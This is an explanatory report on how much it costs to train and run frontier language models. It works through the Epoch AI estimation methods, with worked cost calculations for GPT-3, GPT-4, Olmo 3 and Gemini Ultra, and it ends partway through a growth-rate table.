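# The cost of training frontier language models, 2021 to 2025, and the cost of using models that already exist

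## What is paid for when a language model is trained or used

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one piece at a time. It produces the answers in a chatbot such as ChatGPT. A developer pays to train the model, which means setting billions of internal numbers by running a huge amount of text through it. After that, somebody pays each time the model answers a question. Training a leading model cost a few million dollars in 2021 and hundreds of millions by 2025, but developers rarely publish what they spent, so most of these figures are outsiders' estimates.

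Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (January 2023), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates what training runs cost. His *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy* (January 2023) compares building a model with deploying one.

Forecasters care about these sums because spending limits how fast training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can grow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, compute for frontier language models (the most compute-intensive of their time) has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.49 each year since 2023. Higher spending has to make up the difference. Cost also limits which organisations can train such models.

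### Parameters, tokens and chip-hours

A language model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model processes text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In training, the model predicts each next token, and the software compares the prediction with the real text and makes a small correction to the parameters. Repeating this over trillions of tokens makes the predictions good.

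The amount of arithmetic depends almost entirely on those two counts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains it. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out the correction, takes about twice as many operations because it needs two sets of derivatives, one for how the error changes with the parameters and one for how it changes with the intermediate values passed between the model's layers. The total is about six operations per parameter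 per token.

The rule ignores attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others around it. According to Brown and colleagues, attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total compute in the models they examined. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token, so only those active parameters count. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active, so the calculation should use 37 billion.

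Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, chips built for the purpose, such as NVIDIA's H100. A chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in a number format common in training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same figure for the closely related H800. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills gaps in its database of models, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs.

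A small example shows how the pieces fit. Olmo 3 32B is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens of initial training. The rule gives

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a utilisation of 41% on H100s. At that rate, the work should take about 723,000 chip-hours. The team used 512 chips for 9.5 days and then 1,024 chips for 35 days, or about 977,000 chip-hours. Those durations include crashes and restarts, whereas the 41% describes the run at full speed. Averaged over the whole period, utilisation was nearer 30%. This discrepancy is small by the standards of the field, as Epoch AI allows for a factor of three in either direction even on database entries it labels "Confident".

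### From the first experiments to other people's products

Olmo 3 is much smaller than a frontier model, but its developers published enough to follow the money from start to finish.

A developer first pays for experiments. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, it trains small trial models, compares mixtures of data and loses some runs to mistakes. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that this work took 6.85 million chip-hours for the Olmo 3 family, which includes a model with 7 billion parameters and a larger one. The final runs took 1.49 million. Generating artificial training text took another 4.87 million hours on AMD chips, which are not directly comparable with H100 hours. The developer pays for all of this once, along with staff salaries, and can spread some of the cost over several models. The Olmo team, for example,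 developed its training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the larger one.

The next stage is pre-training, a long period of general training on web pages, scientific papers and computer code. It accounts for most of the chip-hours in the final run. For Olmo 3 32B, pre-training and two shorter stages, on selected data and on long documents, took about 47 days in total. The developer again pays once, for chips and electricity.

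Post-training turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions. The Olmo team trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to problems and is rewarded for those that pass a check. Together, these stages took about nine days. Post-training is also a one-time cost, though a developer can choose to do more. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, or about 113,000 chip-hours, to produce an improved version.

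The factor of six does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model has to write text before it can learn from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one forward pass for the writing and another for a comparison with a reference copy of the model, which brings the count to about ten operations per parameter for each token generated. Chip-hours rise by more than this count suggests, because utilisation also falls. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that update the parameters stood idle about 75% of the time while they waited for new text, and *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a smaller model, records utilisation well below 10% throughout post-training. Reasoning models need the most computation, since they write out long chains of working before they answer. Morrison and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B used 17 times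 as much energy for its own part of post-training as the version that answers directly.

Who pays to run a finished model depends on how it is released. The Allen Institute published the weights (parameters) of Olmo 3, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own or rented chips. Many companies instead keep the weights to themselves and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. The provider then pays for the chips and charges the customer by the token.

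Running a trained model, called inference, costs money with every use. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. For Olmo 3 32B, that is about 64 billion operations per token. Long answers cost more than short ones, and reasoning models write long answers. During reinforcement learning, the Olmo reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

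Some businesses sell products built on models they did not train. A firm that sells a contract-checking tool built on another company's model pays its programmers to write the tool and pays the API provider for each document a customer uploads. The customer pays the firm, usually by subscription. No one in this chain is billed separately for training, so the model's developer can recover what it spent on training only from its margin on inference.

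### Four prices with one name

The cost that a newspaper or company reports for a model may be any of four different figures. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates several of them for the same models, and the estimates differ greatly.

The acquisition cost is the full price of the cluster on which the model trains, including chips, servers and networking equipment. Cottier and colleagues estimate it at $800 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that wants to own its hardware needs this money before training begins, so the acquisition cost is the relevant figure for judging who can enter the field. The cluster can train or run other models afterwards, so the amortised cost of the final training run counts only the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up. With electricity included, the estimate for GPT-4 is $40 million,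 one twentieth of the price of the cluster.

The simpler cloud-rental method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip. Ettinger and colleagues price 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, which gives $2.75 million for Olmo 3 32B. *EngGPT2* gives about 250,000 chip-hours at €2 each, or €500,000. Outsiders like this method because it needs little information, but a rental price includes the cloud company's profit, and large developers tend to own their chips or negotiate private rates. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud-rental figures were on average about twice as high as amortised ones.

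Development cost covers everything needed to produce the model, including experiments, staff and data. It is the hardest of the four to estimate from outside and can be several times the cost of the final run. At the same $2 an hour, the final runs of the Olmo 3 family cost about $3.0 million, and the final runs plus the experiments about $16.7 million, excluding salaries. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs also took only about 10 to 23% of spending on computing for research and development at three commercial developers, OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

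Comparisons that mix these prices can be misleading. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a rental rate. It is less than a hundredth of the $800 million for GPT-4's cluster, but about a seventh of the $40 million amortised cost. Even the second comparison is between a rental price and an ownership price.

### The ladder from training to orchestration

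Most organisations that want a capable model do not train one. They can start from what others have built, at several levels. The less they build themselves, the less they generally spend before the first useful answer, though the cost of each answer does not necessarily fall.

| Way of obtaining a capable model | Main one-time cost | Cost with every use |
|---|---|---|
| Train at the frontier | Experiments, staff, data and the final run | Chips for inference |
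| Replicate an existing model | A full training run, with less trial and error | Chips for inference |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Further training on a smaller set of data | Chips for inference |
| Run open weights unchanged | Setting up the servers | Chips for inference |
| Call an API | Very little | The provider's price per token |

A replicator still pays for its own training run, as Meta did in 2022 with OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3. It may save on exploration, since the original developer has already shown what works. Adaptation, or fine-tuning, saves much more because it starts from finished weights. Hugging Face compares fine-tuning on 1 trillion tokens, a large amount for fine-tuning, with training from scratch on more than 10 trillion. Under the factor-of-six rule, fine-tuning would then take a tenth of the compute or less for a model of the same size. Someone who runs open weights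 unchanged pays for no training, and may not need to rent a chip if the model is small. Hugging Face chose 3 billion parameters for its SmolLM3 model so that it would fit on a phone.

Orchestration means building a product or workflow from calls to existing models, together with tools, data and checks, without training a new base model. The builder either calls the models through an API or runs open weights. A customer-service system, for example, might send an incoming email to a model, let the model look up the order in a database, ask it for a draft reply, and pass the draft to a second model for checking before sending it. The cost of entry is low, and the builder pays it once, for software and testing. But the cost of use can climb quickly, because one email sets off four or five model calls where a plain chatbot would need one.

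Hugging Face advises would-be developers to first spend a few days building on a good open model to see whether prompting, tools or further training will meet their needs. It accepts that training from scratch can make sense when a field has a vocabulary or data structure that existing models handle badly, when the model has to run on unusual hardware, or when a regulator wants to know exactly what went into it. Using an open model can also be preferable to using an API because, as Cottier points out, API customers cannot inspect or freely modify the model and can use it only for purposes the provider allows.

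## Cottier's 2023 method: from training compute to dollars

Most developers don't publish how many chip-hours a training run used or what they paid for them, but outsiders can often estimate the run's compute. In his January 2023 report for Epoch AI, Cottier therefore estimated the cost of the chips for the final training run by dividing that compute by the amount a dollar's worth of chips can perform. The result is closest to an amortised cost, though it leaves out electricity.

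### The formula and its two constants

Cottier's formula is

hardware cost = training compute ÷ (price-performance × utilisation × hardware lifetime)

Price-performance is a chip's peak speed divided by its price, in FLOP per second per dollar. Multiplying it by utilisation and the chip's working lifetime in seconds gives the number of FLOP a dollar of hardware performs before its owner replaces it.

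Cottier used 35% utilisation for every system. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, and he took the midpoint because his data contained both. Actual utilisation varied more widely. The guide lists 43 to 52% for language models that researchers at NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft had tuned for speed, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

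He also assumed that developers replace their chips after two years, or 17,520 hours, and his formula counts the chips as busy for all of that time. Each hour of use would cost a third more if a chip were idle a quarter of the time, and half as much if the developer kept it busy for four years. Both constants match those that Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, used in a 2020 model of when transformative AI might arrive.

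### Pricing by trend line and by actual chip

Cottier took his compute estimates from the database behind Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). He used 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, including translation systems, image generators and game-playing programs as well as language models. The database covers "milestone" systems, which had to pass at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or a significant advance on the best previous results. Its compilers relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which had had less time to collect citations.

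He then found price-performance in two ways. In Method 1, he read the value off a trend line at the system's publication date, regardless of which chips had trained the system. The line comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a study of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of accelerator that NVIDIA sells) released between 2006 and 2021. In that sample, computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years).

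Cottier could use the trend line to price all 124 systems, but it is unrealistic in some ways. Developers buy their chips months or years before they publish a model, when a dollar buys less computing speed than it does at publication. Chips also improve in jumps. In more recent data from Epoch AI, price-performance was almost flat from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

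In Method 2 Cottier used the speed and price of the actual chip each system was trained on. He found hardware information for 78 of the 124 systems and used only the 48 that were trained on NVIDIA GPUs. At least 25 others were trained on Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, for which he had not collected price data. Even the NVIDIA prices are uncertain, because the company does not publish list prices for its data-centre GPUs. Cottier gathered prices from press releases, news articles and expert estimates.

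Method 2 gives costs about twice as high as Method 1 on average, mainly because NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs offered about 2.5 times less speed per dollar than the trend line, which includes gaming cards. According to *Report on Frontier Model Training*, data-centre chips are expensive largely because of their memory and their ability to communicate with one another, which the formula does not count, and NVIDIA's best gaming card had more processing power for machine learning than the chip that trained GPT-4, at a tenth of the price. A developer who splits a large model across thousands of chips needs the fast connections, so the price of the actual chip is a better guide to what the developer spent. Cottier also considered Method 2 more accurate for individual systems.

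The methods also measure chip speed differently. The trend line uses speed in 32-bit arithmetic, while Cottier rated individual chips in their fastest suitable mode, which uses shorter numbers for much of the work. On the V100, the NVIDIA chip that trained GPT-3, that mode is eight times as fast. A trend line based on the faster modes would probably have made the Method 1 estimates even lower.

### GPT-3 worked through

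OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 for outsiders to estimate its cost, and later released measurements that allow a check. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives its exact size as 174.6 billion parameters and its training set as 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

NVIDIA's data sheet (2019) lists a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second for the version of the V100 with fast links to other chips. At 35% utilisation, the chip would run at about 44 trillion FLOP per second, and the work would take about 2.0 million chip-hours. Cottier put the price of a V100 at $9,030, or $0.52 an hour when spread over two years. The run would cost a little over $1.0 million.

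His published figure is $1.1 million. He probably used the peak speed of 112 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA lists for a slower version of the chip, since this gives 2.2 million chip-hours and about $1.15 million. When he used the trend line instead of the V100's own price and speed, his estimate was $700,000.

The GPU rental company Lambda had already published a much higher estimate of $4.6 million, which Li calculated from the same training compute in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*. Li assumed that a V100 would run at 28 trillion FLOP per second, twice its 32-bit peak of 14 trillion. The chip's special circuits can reach 112 trillion, but Li expected language models to get much less than the full speedup from them. Li's assumed speed is a utilisation of 25% relative to that higher peak. At that speed, a single V100 would need 355 years, or 3.1 million hours, and Li priced each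 hour at $1.50.

Li's estimate is about four times Cottier's. The lower speed accounts for a factor of 1.4 and the higher hourly price for a factor of 2.9. Cottier describes Li's price of $1.50 as an on-demand price, the rate for renting by the hour without a commitment, but Li calls it the lowest price available for a three-year reservation. If Li is right, even a customer with a long contract would have paid nearly three times what Cottier thought an owner paid.

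*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI measured a speed of 24.6 trillion FLOP per second per chip during training, so utilisation was only about 20% of the V100's peak of 125 trillion. The run took 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s, or 3.55 million chip-hours. Li's guess about speed was much closer than Cottier's, but Cottier was right to judge the V100 by its faster mode, because the measured speed is well above the chip's 32-bit peak.

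| Basis of the GPT-3 estimate | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier, actual chip | 39 | 2.2 million | $0.52 | $1.1 million |
| Li | 28 | 3.1 million | $1.50 | $4.6 million |
| Measured speed at Cottier's price | 24.6 | 3.55 million | $0.52 | $1.8 million |
| Measured speed at Li's price | 24.6 | 3.55 million | $1.50 | $5.3 million |

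Once the speed is fixed, the remaining gap between $1.8 million and $5.3 million comes entirely from the price of a chip-hour, which depends on whether the chips are owned or rented.

### How fast costs grew

Cottier plotted the logarithm of each system's cost against its publication date and fitted a straight line. The slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year. To see how much the slope depended on which systems were in the data, he refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples and reported the range containing the middle 90% of the slopes. In each resample he also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, which made almost no difference.

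| Systems | Source of price-performance | Number of systems | Growth in cost (OOM a year) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2009–2022 | Trend line (Method 1) | 124 | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.57 |
| All, 2009–2022 | Actual chip (Method 2) | 48 | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| All, 2009–2022 | Weighted mixture of both | | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.56 |
| Large-scale, 2015–2022 | Trend line (Method 1) | 25 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
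| Large-scale, 2016–2022 | Actual chip (Method 2) | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

Cottier's headline rate of 0.49 OOM a year means that costs roughly tripled every year. At 0.2 OOM a year, they would have risen by about 60% a year. Over five years, the higher rate multiplies costs by about 280 and the lower one by ten, so Cottier's projections to 2025 and beyond depended largely on which rate was used.

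Cottier's trend line gave a growth rate of 0.51 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year for all systems, close to what two earlier results imply. Training compute had grown by about 0.65 OOM a year and computing speed per dollar by 0.12, so cost should have grown by about 0.53. Cottier found a lower rate, 0.44, for the 48 systems with known NVIDIA chips when he used the chips' own prices. The trend line gave the same slope for those systems, so the lower rate comes from the smaller sample rather than the prices used.

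Errors in the two constants also have little effect on the growth rate. If chips last three years, every estimate is too high by the same factor, and the growth rate stays the same. It would be a bigger problem if a constant's true value changed over time. Developers seem to have become better at keeping their chips busy, going from 20% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA. If this was a general trend, assuming a fixed 35% makes early systems look too cheap and later ones too expensive, and true costs grew somewhat more slowly than Cottier estimated.

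### Why the largest systems seemed to grow more slowly

The large-scale group contains systems that used far more compute than was usual at the time. Cottier took most of them from the 2022 compute study and added five recent ones after looking at the plot, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. Costs in this group grew at less than half the general rate, which is odd. Cottier pointed out that if this had continued for long, ordinary systems would have overtaken the largest ones.

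AlphaGo, the series of Go-playing programs that DeepMind developed from 2015 to 2017, explains much of this. Cottier used the trend line to put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, the last of his AlphaGo systems, at $1.5 million. That is about 5,000 times (3.7 OOM) the value of the line for all systems at the time. No system in his data cost more until the language model Megatron-Turing NLG, at $2.1 million, about four years later. PaLM cost an estimated $3.2 million in 2022 but was only about 50 times the line's value. Because the large-scale group begins with such extreme cases, a line fitted to it starts high and rises slowly.

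Cottier's checks on different periods give a rough idea of the effect. He found growth of 0.44 OOM a year for all systems from September 2015 onwards, and 0.58 when he started from October 2017, after the last AlphaGo publication. But the later start also removes unrelated systems from those two years, and the intervals around the two rates overlap heavily.

The regression on actual chips is only weak support for the slow growth. It gives 0.2 OOM a year without any AlphaGo systems, which trained on TPUs, but it has only six data points and also appears to begin with an outlier. GNMT, a Google translation system from September 2016, cost an estimated $300,000, more than 1,000 times the trend at the time. Cottier's summary table also shows the fitted cost for this group rising from $200 to $70,000. That would be growth of about 0.45 OOM a year, not 0.2, so it is probably an error. Cottier included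 the regression for completeness and recommended against using its result.

Cottier nevertheless concluded from the 25 systems that spending on the largest models was growing more slowly than spending in general, and treated the AlphaGo systems as a reason for extra uncertainty. This conclusion has not held up well. In *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, Cottier and Rahman (2024) found growth equivalent to about 0.45 OOM a year for the largest models, which is above the top of the 2023 interval and close to the rate for all systems.

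### Costs outside the formula

The formula covers only the purchase price of the accelerators. Cottier estimated the cost of electricity separately for GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues put the training run's consumption at 1,287 megawatt-hours, including cooling and other data-centre overheads. At the average US price of $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, this comes to about $167,000, which would add 15% to his $1.1 million for the chips. He had no comparable figure for switches and cables, and guessed that they add about 20%.

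Cottier did not estimate what developers spend on staff, experiments, failed runs, or collecting and preparing data. He also left out maintenance and everything developers spend after training to adapt the model and run it for users.

Method 2 also excludes TPUs, which Google and DeepMind used to train many of their largest systems, including PaLM and the AlphaGo programs. Megatron-Turing NLG is the most expensive system in the Method 2 data, at $3.0 million, because several competing systems are missing.

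### How far off Cottier thought he was

Two of the likely errors Cottier examined make the actual-chip estimates too high. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and he guessed that companies paid half the reported price. About 77% of his systems had industry involvement, so this discount lowers the average cost by 39%. Chips also get cheaper after release, so he took off another 25%. Together, these corrections reduce the estimates to 0.46 times their original value.

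Other errors make the estimates too low. Cottier guessed that a fifth of the systems had trained on rented chips at three times the cost of owning them, which raises the average by 40%. He added 20% for electricity and 20% for networking equipment. Together these corrections would double the estimates, but they almost exactly offset the downward corrections, which surprised him.

He then estimated how far off the estimate for a single system could be. He assumed that the chip's price, the training compute and the hardware lifetime could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, and that utilisation could be anywhere between 10% and 60%. Drawing 10,000 random combinations from these ranges gave a 90% interval from 0.2 to 5 times the estimate.

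Other people's estimates for the same models were much higher than Cottier's, even after he allowed for the profit in cloud prices. He concluded that the true cost was probably about twice the Method 2 figure, with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 10 times. He based the doubling on little evidence. He compared his figure for PaLM with a discounted version of one outside estimate, got a ratio of about 1.6 and rounded it up.

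Doubling gives $2.2 million for GPT-3, with an interval from about $0.4 million to $11 million. The measured data suggest this was a good correction. At Cottier's price, the 3.55 million chip-hours cost $1.8 million, and electricity and his 20% allowance for networking bring the total to about $2.4 million. Microsoft, which supplied the cluster, may have paid less than the reported price for its chips, and OpenAI may have paid Microsoft more than the chips cost to own.

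## The 2024 cost model: hardware depreciation, energy and cloud rent

Cottier's 2023 formula counted only the cost of the chips and treated them as worthless after two years. It also could not price Google's TPUs from actual hardware costs, which he recommended fixing in his report for Epoch AI. In 2024, Cottier and five colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University replaced the formula with a method that adds servers, networking equipment and electricity, and that includes TPUs. Their main estimates still cover only the final training run, but for four models they separately calculated costs that include staff and experiments.

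### The price of a cluster

NVIDIA's data-centre chips usually sit eight to a server, along with ordinary processors, memory and fast links between the chips. Switches and cables then join the servers into a cluster. The method starts with the price of one chip and scales it up:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × server factor × networking factor

Cottier and colleagues used the earliest chip price they could find. To calculate the server factor, they divided the price of NVIDIA's eight-chip DGX server by the price of eight separate chips. This gave 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. For all other chips they used the average, about 1.64.

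The networking factor comes from an estimate that connections between servers make up 19% of the price of an H100 cluster. The servers make up the other 81%, so the factor is 1/0.81, or about 1.23. A hardware expert told the team that the networking share was between 10% and 20% for A100 clusters, so 1.23 is near the top of the plausible range.

Together the two factors double the price of a chip.

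### Value lost during the run

A cluster loses value as newer chips offer more speed for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assumed that speed per dollar improves by a factor of 1.38 a year (0.14 orders of magnitude) and that old hardware loses value at the same rate. A chip is then worth about 72% of its original price after one year and half after a little over two years.

The first step is to find what the hardware was worth when training began:

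start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

For NVIDIA chips, depreciation starts 90 days after the chip goes on sale, to allow for delivery. Developers seldom announce when training began, so the team usually estimated the date by taking the publication date and subtracting the length of the run and another 60 days for testing the model and writing the paper.

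The second step is to find how much of that value the run uses up:

amortised hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, converts the rate from powers of ten into an ordinary yearly rate of about 32%. This approximates a curve with a straight line, so over a full year it gives a loss of 32% instead of the exact 28%, but most runs are much shorter, so the error is small. The approximation is useful because it requires only the total chip-hours, which outsiders can often estimate without knowing how many chips ran for how many days.

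The results are not very sensitive to the depreciation rate. Using 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowers the estimates by 15% on average, and using 0.18 raises them by 10%. With faster depreciation, the hardware is worth less at the start but loses a larger share of its value during the run, and the two effects partly cancel. Epoch AI later estimated that speed per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, very close to the rate in the paper.

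### Electricity

The method prices electricity separately:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × share of rated power drawn × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

Rated power here includes each chip's share of the server. Cottier and colleagues assumed that NVIDIA hardware draws 75% of its rated power on average during training and that TPUs draw 43%. The overhead for cooling and power distribution is a factor of 1.1 for the largest data-centre owners, such as Google and Microsoft, and 1.25 for everyone else. The electricity price is the average industrial price in the year the developer published the model.

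### GPT-4 worked through

OpenAI has not said what hardware it used for GPT-4. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 A100s and training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and labels the entry "Speculative". Its table of training times gives 95 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives 90 to 100 days, but that figure comes from the same Epoch AI database.

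These inputs ultimately come from secondhand reports, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its estimation guide. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives a similar duration but only about 20,000 chips.

With Epoch AI's figures, the run took

25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours = 57.0 million chip-hours.

That implies utilisation of about 33%, which is normal for a large run. But this is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI derived the compute figure from the same reports about hardware and duration.

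An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. With the server and networking factors, this becomes

$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip,

or about $766 million for 25,000 chips. The paper's figure is $800 million.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the run began around May, some 1.75 years after the first A100s would have reached buyers. By then the hardware was worth 57% of its original price, or about $17,400 per chip. The amortised hardware cost is

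$17,400 × (57.0 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 ≈ $36.5 million.

NVIDIA rates the A100 at 400 watts. Epoch AI now multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, which gives 728 watts. If the server draws 75% of that and the data centre adds its 10% overhead, each chip accounts for about 0.6 kilowatts, and the whole run would have used about 34 million kilowatt-hours. At $0.078 per kilowatt-hour, which Patel and Nishball treat as a standard US rate, the electricity would have cost $2.7 million. The total of $39.2 million is close to the paper's estimate of $40 million.

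| Part of the amortised cost | GPT-4, as worked out here | Share for GPT-4 | Average share for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | $17.8 million | 45% | 44% |
| Rest of the server | $11.8 million | 30% | 29% |
| Networking between servers | $6.9 million | 18% | 17% |
| Electricity | $2.7 million | 7% | 9% |

These are all shares of the hardware and electricity cost of the final run. The paper's abstract has lower figures, such as 2 to 6% for electricity, because it gives shares of total development cost, including staff and experiments, for a few models. The split between chips, servers and networking is approximate because it comes from the fixed factors rather than each cluster's bills.

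If Patel and Nishball are right about the number of chips, both totals fall by a fifth, to about $610 million for the cluster and $31 million for the run.

### Why the cluster costs 20 times as much as the run

On these assumptions, GPT-4's cluster had lost about $330 million of its original value before training began, and none of that loss counts towards the cost of GPT-4. During the run, the cluster lost only about 8% of its remaining value. If OpenAI had trained the model as soon as the chips arrived, the same run would have used up $64 million of hardware value. The gap between the two prices is wider for shorter runs. Even on new chips, a 33-day run, the median in the paper's data, uses up only about 3% of the purchase price.

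The amortised figure therefore depends on someone having a good use for the cluster before and after the training run, because it does not account for chips that stand idle between projects. A company that buys a cluster for one model and finds no other use for it has spent much closer to the acquisition cost.

The assumed depreciation rate is also questionable. Cottier and colleagues list the A100 at $12,500 in 2022, only 17% below its 2020 price, while their rate implies a fall of almost half over two years. Demand for AI chips can hold up the price of an old chip even when better ones are on sale. A rate fitted to those two prices would put GPT-4's hardware cost at only about $15 million, because the cluster would have lost so little value during the run. Two prices are not enough to establish a better rate, but they suggest that the true rate can be well outside the 0.10 to 0.18 range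 the team tested as plausible.

Estimates that start from a company's spending are much higher. *Report on Frontier Model Training* puts the total cost of GPT-4 at half a billion dollars, partly because leaks indicated that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022. That money also paid for work other than GPT-4's final run, so the higher estimate does not contradict the $40 million.

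### Pricing chips that Google does not sell

Google uses TPUs in its own data centres and rents some to customers, but it has never sold them, so Cottier and colleagues had no purchase price to start from. They made a low and a high estimate of what each generation cost Google and took the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two estimates).

The low estimate starts from the cost of manufacturing an H100 with its share of the server, about $8,665. The team scaled this by the TPU's speed relative to the H100, then adjusted for the date, because the same speed cost more to produce in earlier years. The TPU v4, released in 2021, has 28% of the H100's speed, so the calculation is

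$8,665 × 0.28 × 1.48 ≈ $3,600.

Subtracting the server's cost leaves about $2,200 for the chip. The true cost is probably higher, because Google also pays to design the chip and makes fewer chips than NVIDIA.

The high estimate, about $12,100, is what an NVIDIA chip of the same speed would have sold for at the time. This is probably too high, since NVIDIA charges more than its chips cost to make. The geometric mean is about $5,200, and the figures for the other generations are also a little over $5,000.

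The high cost estimate for the TPU v4 is more than five times the low one. Cottier and colleagues treat the cost of a TPU as accurate to within a factor of four, and that of an NVIDIA chip to within a factor of two. They also had to assume that the server and networking factors for NVIDIA hardware apply to Google's, which has a different design.

These assumptions strongly affect the estimate for Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models. Its estimated amortised cost is $30 million, less than GPT-4's, although Epoch AI estimates that Google used more than twice as much compute to train it as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues say the figure is low because Google avoids the markup on NVIDIA chips and because the TPU v4 had lost more than half its value in the two years between its announcement and the training run.

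### The same runs at rental prices

The cloud-rental estimates require only chip-hours and an hourly price. Cottier and colleagues collected 90 rental prices from 2015 to 2023. For each model, they looked for the price of the chip used to train it, from the most likely provider (such as Microsoft for OpenAI), shortly before training began. They also asked cloud companies for quotes and found that customers could negotiate prices well below the public rates. They therefore used the discounted price for a three-year commitment, even though most developers would not need the chips for that long.

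The *AI Index Report 2024*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, published the first estimates from this method. It estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. Over 57.0 million chip-hours, that is about $1.37 per chip-hour, compared with an amortised cost of $0.69.

The cloud company's profit explains only part of the difference between the rental and amortised figures. Rent also covers the data-centre building, maintenance, the people who run it and the hours when no customer is using the chips. An owner pays for these too, but the amortised method leaves them out, so its figure is probably too low. The rental figure is probably too high for a company like OpenAI, which had a private arrangement with Microsoft.

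The gap is much wider for Gemini Ultra. Stanford HAI puts its training cost at $191 million, more than six times the amortised estimate. Google does not pay its own list prices, so $191 million is a better estimate of what an outside customer would have paid for the run than of what Google spent.

Epoch AI later applied the rental method to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, chip-hours vary by a factor of more than four and the hourly price by a factor of two, so when a developer discloses little, the amount of hardware used can be more uncertain than its price.

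### Growth from 2016 to 2023

To measure the trend, Cottier and colleagues started with Epoch AI's database of 796 notable models. Of these, 276 had compute estimates and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They kept the models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released, which left 41 with an amortised cost. As in 2023, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against publication date.

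| Measure of cost | Number of models | Growth per year | 90% interval | Growth (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and electricity | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.38 |
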